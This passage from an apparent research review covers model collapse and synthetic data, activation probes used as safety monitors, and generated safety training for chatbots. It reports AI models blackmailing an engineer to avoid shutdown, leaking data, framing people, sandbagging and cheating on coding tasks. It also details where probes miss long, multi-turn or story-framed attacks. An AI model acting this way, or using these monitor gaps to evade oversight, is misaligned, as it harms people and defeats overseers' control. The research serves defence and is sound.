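The two papers differ on the value of a little real data because they assume different faults in the generated data. In *A Tale of Tails*, the generated labels are all correct but the rare inputs are missing, so real examples can supply them. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the inputs have the right distribution but the labels follow the wrong rule, so the generated examples keep pulling the model away from the rule behind the real labels. A developer can check for wrong labels by having people label a sample of generated inputs, but this would not reveal missing inputs.

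### Eight definitions of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers on the subject. The table applies each definition to the linear model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues with accumulated data, where the error rises by at most 64% and then levels off.

| Definition of collapse | Does the linear model with accumulation collapse? |
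|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in average error | Probably not, though few papers define "catastrophic" |
| Any rise in average error | Yes |
| Average error that grows without limit | No |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | The theorem does not measure it |
| A change in how error falls with more data | Yes |
| Loss or blending of whole groups of real data | The theorem does not measure it |
| Loss of rare real data | The theorem does not measure it |
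| Appearance of data unlike anything real | The theorem does not measure it |

The fifth definition applies because the error levels off while the dataset keeps growing. With n times as many real examples, the error would have fallen to about 1/n of its initial value.

The table also shows why Gerstgrasser and colleagues can report that accumulation avoids collapse while *Strong Model Collapse* finds it in almost any mixture. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded as the rounds continue, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether it still falls towards zero as data are added. They also make different assumptions about the generator. In the accumulation theory, its mistakes come from random noise and shrink if each round has more examples, whereas in *Strong Model Collapse* the gap between the two labelling rules stays fixed however large the dataset becomes.

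Schaeffer and colleagues give an example of researchers drawing opposite conclusions from one graph. It showed an image generator's score becoming twice as bad by the fifth round and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the score had worsened, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the score had levelled off.

Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues prove both that the variance vanishes and that the expected squared distance between the original and fitted normal distributions grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the mean, which drifts at random from round to round. With 100 samples and the corrected variance estimate, the expected squared drift grows by 1% of the original variance each round. The loss of spread, which makes the tails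 vanish, contributes only a limited amount.

Whether the language-model experiments show collapse also depends on the definition. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity on real text rose at first and then settled about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They do not count this as collapse if the term means unlimited error or the loss of real data. Shumailov and colleagues call it collapse because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

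Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on discarding all earlier data after each round, which leading laboratories have no reason to do. Schaeffer and one co-author also worked on the accumulation study, so they are partly defending their own result, but their point about assumptions is sound. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the disappearance of rare data a real threat. To detect it, they distinguish population risk, the average loss over all real data, from tail risk, the average loss over rare real data. A safety claim about rare failures needs a test of tail risk.

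### What a verifier adds

Developers often filter generated data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates examples, a verifier (a person, program or model) accepts or rejects each one, and the model retrains on the accepted ones.

In their linear regression model, θ* is the true set of coefficients and θ_c is the set at the centre of the verifier's knowledge. The verifier accepts an input x with label y if y is close enough to the answer that θ_c would give:

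|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise in the labels. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

After one round of training on generated examples that a verifier has accepted, the model's error has three parts. The first comes from randomness in the generated examples and shrinks as more examples are accepted. The second comes from the limited real data used to train the first model, and filtering reduces it by removing examples that the verifier rates as implausible. The third is the verifier's bias. One round therefore improves the model if the verifier is accurate enough and accepts enough examples.

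Over many rounds, the model moves towards θ_c. The theorem bounds the expected squared distance after k rounds by

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + a noise term,

where ρ is below 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but does not change where it ends.

For a single coefficient, suppose the true value is 10, the first model estimates 9 and the verifier's centre is 10.2. If each round closes 20% of the remaining distance to 10.2, the estimate reaches almost exactly 10 after eight rounds, then continues towards 10.2. The final error of 0.2 is smaller than the initial error of 1, but with a verifier centred at 12 the final error would be 2. The developer needs real test data to find the best round, because the accepted examples match the verifier more and more closely and so don't show when to stop.

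Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds, keeping the 10% of generated images for each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. Quality improved early and then plateaued. The best retrained generator reached an FID of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, quality deteriorated badly.

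The strongest verifier had learned from those 60,000 real images, so its choices passed information from real data to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or a decline. The verifier also more often rejected the kinds of digit that were hardest to generate, which reduced variety.

They also fine-tuned a small language model to summarise news articles. The verifier kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, and the model's scores rose for several rounds before levelling off. A company filtering responses to new requests would not have human-written answers to compare them with. Without filtering, the scores fluctuated around their starting level for 15 rounds, so there was no clear collapse for the verifier to prevent.

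A biased verifier can make the loss of rare cases worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that generated data gradually lose variety, at a power-law rate, when organisations each check the data against their own small, narrow collection of real data. If the company's verifier has seen only customers who write standard English, it may reject realistic slang as implausible, and each round will contain less of it. The verifier also cannot bring back a kind of request that the generator no longer writes, because it can only accept or reject what the generator produces.

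### Fresh real data and other models' output

In the accumulation experiments, real data entered only at the start. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop in which every round adds both fresh real data and generated data to an accumulated pool. Let α be the real share of each addition. Suppose that a generator trained on N real examples has an error proportional to N^(−q), where error means a distance between distributions, such as total variation. After t rounds, the error is then at most proportional to

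t^(−min(q, α)), with an extra factor of log t when q = α.

The exponent α arises because old generated data stays in the pool. Output from all the earlier generators makes up a share 1 − α of the pool, so the new generator's error includes 1 − α times their average error. That average falls slowly because it still includes the first generators, which have the largest errors.

The generator therefore converges to the real distribution for any α above zero, but the guaranteed convergence is very slow when α is small. With q = ½, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds when α = 60% and 1,024 times as many when α = 10%. The guarantee also covers rare cases last, since a bound on total variation guarantees nothing about a one-in-1,000 request until the bound falls below 0.001.

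This result is compatible with the lasting penalty in *Strong Model Collapse*, where the generator never improves. Wang and colleagues let the generator improve at every round and assume that its error would fall towards zero with enough real data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models trained each round on fresh real data and the latest model's output, with no older data kept. It identifies four sources of error and shows that one of them, truncation, causes progressive drift by itself despite the fresh data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough to stop collapse.

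The real data must also be representative. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data always come from the same biased source, the generator converges to the biased distribution at the same rate. If the company collects fresh requests only from its largest customers, its generator will imitate those customers, however many rounds it runs.

Many developers train models on the output of other companies' models as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these relationships as a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never changes, like natural data or a model that nobody retrains. They define a model as collapsing if its error grows without bound relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

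They prove that collapse depends only on which arrows exist. A model collapses if it receives nothing from a stable source, directly or indirectly, or if it learns from such a model, even through intermediaries. Suppose three suppliers retrain their models only on one another's output, and the company trains on 90% customer requests and 10% text from one supplier. The suppliers' errors grow without limit, and a tenth of an unlimited error is still unlimited, so the company's model collapses too. Adding a single arrow can also make a stable source unstable. If the developer of a fixed teacher model starts retraining it only on its students' output, the teacher and all its students can collapse.

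These conclusions hold in the limit of infinitely many rounds, provided that every arrow supplies at least a fixed share of the training data and the training sets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For a company that trains once on a supplier's output, the supplier's present error matters, not the shape of the network. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) similarly distinguishes collapse, which builds up over rounds, from inheriting a teacher model's traits, which can happen in a single round.

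### Losing relevant variables before training

A developer with thousands of candidate input variables may rank them by their correlation with the label and keep only the top few before training the final model, a step called screening. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that labels from a chain of models can cause screening to discard variables that matter.

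In this theory, each labelling model learns from r examples with p variables, where r is smaller than p, and then labels the data for the next model. When the variables are independent, each round multiplies the average strength of the original signal by r/p. With 500 examples and 1,000 variables, about 0.1% of that strength remains after ten rounds. If the labels contain no added noise, screening the variables eventually becomes a random choice. At that point, if three variables matter and the developer keeps 100 of the 1,000, the chance of keeping all three is about 0.1%.

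Retraining the final model on real labels does not undo this loss, because the model never receives the discarded variables. The remaining variables can make up for the discarded ones only to the extent that the two are correlated. Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. Over successive rounds of generated labels, three screening methods chose variables that differed increasingly from those chosen with real labels. Models fitted to the selected variables with real labels also became less accurate.

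Keeping real labels for a fixed share of the screening data limits the damage. With a 10% share, the average gap in score between relevant and irrelevant variables settles at 10% of its original size, so a small sample may still miss it. Accumulating data can avoid the problem, but only if the relevant variables still rank highest in the combined data. If correlations between variables have reversed the ranking, a larger sample makes the wrong choice more likely. A developer who has a few real labels can screen with those alone and use the generated labels for later training, provided there are enough real labels to rank the variables reliably.

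## Experiments on safety monitors trained on generated conversations

The company that sells the chatbot filter could also monitor what happens inside the chatbot. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations xⱼ at each token by learned weights w, averages the results over the n tokens of a conversation and adds a constant b:

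score = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or pass it to a check that uses more compute. A probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model computes anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than monitors that run a second, medium-sized language model.

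Training a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, and developers seldom have many. Models rarely deceive their users in ways that anyone can confirm, and conversations about illness or crime are private. Developers therefore usually have a language model write the conversations. They then run these conversations through the monitored model and train the probe on the resulting activations.

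Researchers mostly score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how a probe will perform at a particular threshold.

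### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to flag conversations in which a chatbot's mistake could do serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, its examples relied too heavily on a few telltale words. They then had it invent varied situations before writing messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded examples that had ambiguous stakes or that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise from words such as "minor".

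The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. On six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical notes and records of tool use, the best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about as good as the medium-sized language models tested as monitors. Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test set improved the probes further, and the generated examples still helped when 256 labelled examples from that source were available.

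GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, so the training and test data may share its labelling mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels. They also found mistakes by the probes that don't show up in the average scores. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

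### How many generated examples a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 examples written by four language models and tested them on 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations. Each model wrote examples from two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets.

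The table gives AUROC for probes on Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generators and each concept's evaluation sets. The last column gives the AUROC of the same kind of probe when trained on some examples from the evaluation sets and tested on the rest.

| Concept | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples | Trained on the evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
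| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Reply follows instruction | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The activations contain enough information to reach 0.98, so the shortfall comes from the generated data. With the detailed prompt, high-stakes probes levelled off at 110 to 170 examples and most harmful-reply probes at 110 to 350. No instruction probe levelled off before 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590. The concepts came in the same order with three smaller monitored models.

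Real examples were more useful than generated ones. Checkervarty also trained probes on real examples from the same sources as the evaluation sets, but separate from those sets. For harmful replies, 80 real examples gave an AUROC of 0.93, which no generator matched with 590 examples. For instruction following, 110 real examples gave 0.88, higher than the four generators' average with 590 examples, although the best generator reached 0.93.

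Part of the shortfall may come from labels rather than from unrealistic conversations. When a language model audited one of the harmful-reply sets, it rejected about a sixth of the contested labels, mostly because they described the user's request and not the reply. A probe can learn this error from that set but not from correctly labelled generated examples. The scores also depend on some real data, because Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 examples from the evaluation sets' sources to decide when to stop training.

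### Kinds of conversation and examples per kind

To find out why instruction probes need more data, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number n of examples grew:

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is called the half-gain size. The median m was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

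Checkervarty then divided the generated examples into kinds, one for each evaluation set. For each set, Checkervarty trained one probe on only the matching kind, another on all kinds mixed, and a third on the mixture without the matching kind.

| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of the gain that remains without the matching kind |
|---|---|---|---|
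| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Reply follows instruction | 11 | 117 | 67% |

For each concept, a probe needs about ten examples to learn a single kind of conversation. The concepts differ in how much learning one kind helps the probe recognise the others. Examples of a risky medical procedure help a probe recognise a risky tool call, but examples of needless refusals do little to help it recognise a reply that contradicts a supplied document. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts to this difference. The figure was 66% with real examples.

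Some results fall far below the medians in the table. One harmful-reply set consists of dangerous requests that the assistant should decline. Probes trained without generated examples of that kind made only 35% of the gain on this set, compared with a median of 90% for the concept. A developer who didn't think to include such examples would have a monitor that did well on average but had a serious weakness on these requests, much like the earlier filter whose generator wrote no mixed-language requests.

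Checkervarty proposes a test that a developer can run before seeing any deployment data. The developer lists K kinds of conversation, generates examples of each, trains a probe on one kind and measures its AUROC, T, on the generated examples of the others. The mixed set should then need roughly

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and the multiplier is 1. If a probe trained on one kind can only guess on the others, T is 0.5 and the multiplier is K. With six kinds and T = 0.80, as for instruction following, the multiplier is 3.

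The formula is a rough guide. When computed from generated examples, it came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for eight of 13 evaluation sets, but for one set it predicted 3.1 when the measured value was 32. Generated test examples also make transfer look easier than it is. The probes behind the three values of T scored 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80 on other kinds of generated conversation, but only 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66 on the evaluation sets. T still ranked the concepts correctly, so a developer can use it to tell which monitor needs the larger budget, but not to discover a kind of conversation that is missing from the list.

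A model can also generate new cases from a few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and had it write more. Doubling the number of positive examples with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using generated emails to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, and a human review found that some of the generated emails were very similar. This fits Checkervarty's result, since near-copies of one email add examples but no new kinds of email.

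### Replies that the monitored model did not write

Many training conversations are off-policy, meaning that their replies came from another model or a template rather than from the monitored model. This matters little for a probe applied only to users' requests, which the model never writes, but it matters more for a probe meant to detect the model's lies. The model's activations depend only on the text, whoever wrote it, but the model seldom produces text to which it assigns low probability. Its own lies may therefore differ systematically from those in the training set.

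Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied this problem in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) and, according to Checkervarty, found that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour". The effect is largest for behaviours that depend on the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. Deception is an example, since the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play.

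von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how badly published lie-detection probes can fail. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions twice, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist. On the model's own answers, most probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed a neutral prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt.

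The researchers removed that clue by placing both answers after the same role-play prompt. One probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe whose training set paired true and false replies to identical prompts fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. The drops don't isolate the effect of off-policy text, because the change both removed the clue and made the true answers off-policy.

Another test separated truth from obedience. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on such pairs. In their training data, honest answers had usually also followed instructions, and the probes had learned to detect obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instructions required a false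 answer, and their new probe scored 0.98 in both role-play tests. They expect to find more misleading patterns. On the newer Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known patterns but only 0.17 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

Training a probe on one kind of deception also seems not to substitute for training it on another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a single model with 8 billion parameters, on which a probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading scenarios but only 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while the best probe for each type of deception improved it by up to 0.108.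 They picked those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, and a developer would have to know in advance which type to expect.

The dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026) was built for breadth, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. Nearly all of it is off-policy, meaning that the models under study did not generate it. When the researchers had models play deception games, they added off-policy examples so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

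Such probes are also difficult to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers can normally find the faults of generated training data by testing the probe on real data, but they have almost no real test data for strategic deception.

### Probes for Gemini

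Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows that an otherwise good monitor can perform poorly when its training data leaves out a kind of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set combined short attack requests curated by security experts, ordinary user traffic with personal details removed, and generated conversations that turn malicious over several messages. For most probes they left out very long prompts, because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

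They then tested the probes on long prompts, which they made by inserting attack requests before, after or between large collections of code. The ordinary long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as a conventional monitor and judged the same requests.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall error |
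|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. A 50-token request inside 900,000 tokens of code makes up less than 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the many tokens of code can still outweigh the request. The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless code elsewhere cannot dilute the signal. It missed only 3.0% of long attacks, even though it was trained on no long prompts. A suitable design can therefore sometimes make up for missing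 training data, if the developer knows what is missing.

The attention probe missed seven in eight long attacks, yet its overall error was only 3.5%. That figure is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but it can hide a nearly complete failure on one kind of attack. The rolling-window probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, even though the training set included generated multi-turn attacks.

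Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the two types of monitor. The probe classified the clear cases, and the roughly 8% of requests with intermediate scores went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has used the findings to put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini.

### High AUROC and few false alarms

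A monitor that reads every conversation has to keep false alarms rare, and AUROC is a poor measure of whether it can. Suppose 2% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful one, and the other 98% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.98. But if the monitor may flag only 1% of harmless requests, its threshold has to be above every harmful request's score, so it catches none of them.

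The high-stakes probes show a milder version of this. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 were, the probe would raise about 23 false alarms for every correct one. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter before a check that takes more compute. Live traffic is probably also harder to classify, because they removed conversations with ambiguous stakes from the test sets.

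Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme case in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. A probe predicted whether the agent would follow the instructions. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

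False alarms can also add up over repeated attempts, and each of Gao's cases included up to ten. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of flagging a harmless task at least once. The company therefore has to decide whether its limit applies to each message or each task before it chooses a threshold.

It also needs enough real harmless cases to set that threshold. As with the conformal threshold, limiting false alarms to 5% at 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent cases, and limiting them to 1% takes 299. Harmless cases are plentiful and usually much easier to find than real attacks, but they still have to resemble later use. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set one AgentDojo threshold for 10% false alarms. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the rate was 18.7%.

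## Experiments on language models given generated safety training

Developers also use generated data to train chatbots to behave safely. They want this training to work in situations nobody thought to include, so the main experiments measure how far its effects extend beyond the generated examples.

### How developers make a safety corpus

The simplest safety corpus consists of scenarios and answers. A model writes situations that tempt an AI system to misbehave, a model answers each one, and a judge model discards the answers in which the system misbehaves. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot to reproduce the remaining answers.

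Some corpora also draw on written principles for how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. After a model drafts an answer, another copy receives the relevant principles and rewrites the answer to follow them more closely.

Developers can also generate documents that look like ordinary web text, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories, instead of conversations. These documents discuss the principles or portray AI systems that behave well. Researchers call training on them synthetic document fine-tuning, and also midtraining when it comes between pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and fine-tuning on conversations.

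*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes such documents. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, splits them into several thousand subtypes, and drafts several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude reviews every draft against the constitution and rewrites it where needed. Finally, a verifier scores the documents and drops the poor ones, so any bias in its scoring carries over into the corpus.

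### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured this behaviour with three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

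They attribute the failures to gaps in what the safety training covered. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but in the tests the model acts on its own, reading and sending emails. They suggest that in unfamiliar settings the model falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

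To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an AI system turned down a temptation much like those in the tests. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then improved the answers by generating them with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about its role, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The new answers took the same correct action as before, but more often explained the ethical reasons for it. Training on them lowered misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

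However, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on a held-out automated assessment that covers a wider range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes a test less able to detect a problem while doing little to fix it. Their example is a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

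### Ethical advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude discusses the considerations and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour on the three tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on the held-out assessment.

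Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite its answers. To make the data, Claude wrote each user's question, revised it, and drafted an answer under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this last step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than the untrained model's 22%. When only the question revision was skipped, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full version.

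This ablation complicates the 28-fold comparison. Without this rewriting step, the much smaller advice dataset reached only 19%, while the test-like scenarios reached 3% with an added system prompt. The advantage of the advice data therefore comes at least partly from better answers, not only from the choice of situation. A cleaner comparison would use datasets of the same size and apply the same rewriting to both.

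### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues began with a base model, which has had only pretraining. They trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that act well, then on a small set of general conversations. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but with a large corpus the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still high. These rates come from a single test and a different starting point, so they aren't comparable with the earlier fall from 22% to 3%.

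The model recalled the constitution less accurately when Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers. They suggest this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while chat data mainly teaches them how to use what they know. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried.

The effect also survived reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its highly scored outputs more likely. The models given documents still did better than one that had received only general fine-tuning. But the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so reinforcement learning pushed the models in the same direction as the documents had.

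Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They fine-tuned two models on the same conversations, which expressed preferences for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one model on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

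They then tested the method on agents that could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Training on documents explaining a model spec, then on ordinary single-turn conversations that complied with it, cut the misbehaviour rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero even without the documents, so for that model the documents may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

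In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added generated documents to the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The documents made up about 1% of the text and described AI systems choosing well in high-stakes situations. Each test question described a dilemma and offered two actions. The base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time without the generated documents and 9% with them. After fine-tuning on conversations and preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them, under a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

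### OpenAI's weaker results

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tried Tice and colleagues' approach on a more capable model. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI and gave a third copy none. They then trained all three to reason on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

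On the two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps and better scores for every copy. On a set of chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had received no documents. On tests of agents, which included impossible coding tasks that can lead a model to cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

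The table compares the four experiments.

| Work | Generated documents | Model | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about AI | Claude | General conversations | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a model spec | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Conversations that follow the same spec | Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
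| Tice and colleagues | AI systems choosing well in specific scenarios | 6.9 billion parameters | Conversations and preference training, with some safety examples | 9% harmful choices, against 34% without the documents |
| OpenAI | A sample of the documents from Tice and colleagues | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning training, no safety examples | Better answers near the documents, no consistent effect elsewhere |

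The results partly agree. OpenAI and Tice et al. both found an effect on two-choice questions. OpenAI's chat tests included a blackmail scenario, in which the copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones. This agrees with the results for Claude.

Both groups also found that documents about misbehaving AI can help. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model given such documents made fewer harmful choices after the later training than the model given no added documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make the subject of AI alignment more prominent to the model. If so, some of the benefit comes from the topic rather than from the examples of good behavior.

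Differences in the documents may explain much of the remaining disagreement. OpenAI used accounts of fictional AI systems facing particular choices. Anthropic's documents describe Claude's principles and character, and later conversations train the model to act as Claude, so both concern the same character. Li and colleagues likewise taught a spec and then gave examples of following it. OpenAI's negative result is therefore evidence about one kind of document, as its researchers point out. They add that 340 million tokens may have been too few, though 41 million tokens of documents were enough for large gains in Li and colleagues' experiments on the amount of fine-tuning data.

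The later training differed just as much. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it supported the documents' message. Kutasov and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which isolates the effect of the documents but also removes examples that might have shown the model how to apply their message. Tice and colleagues did not study reasoning training. The models also differ in size and in how well they behaved at the start, and none of the four groups varied all these factors one at a time.

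### What later training can undo

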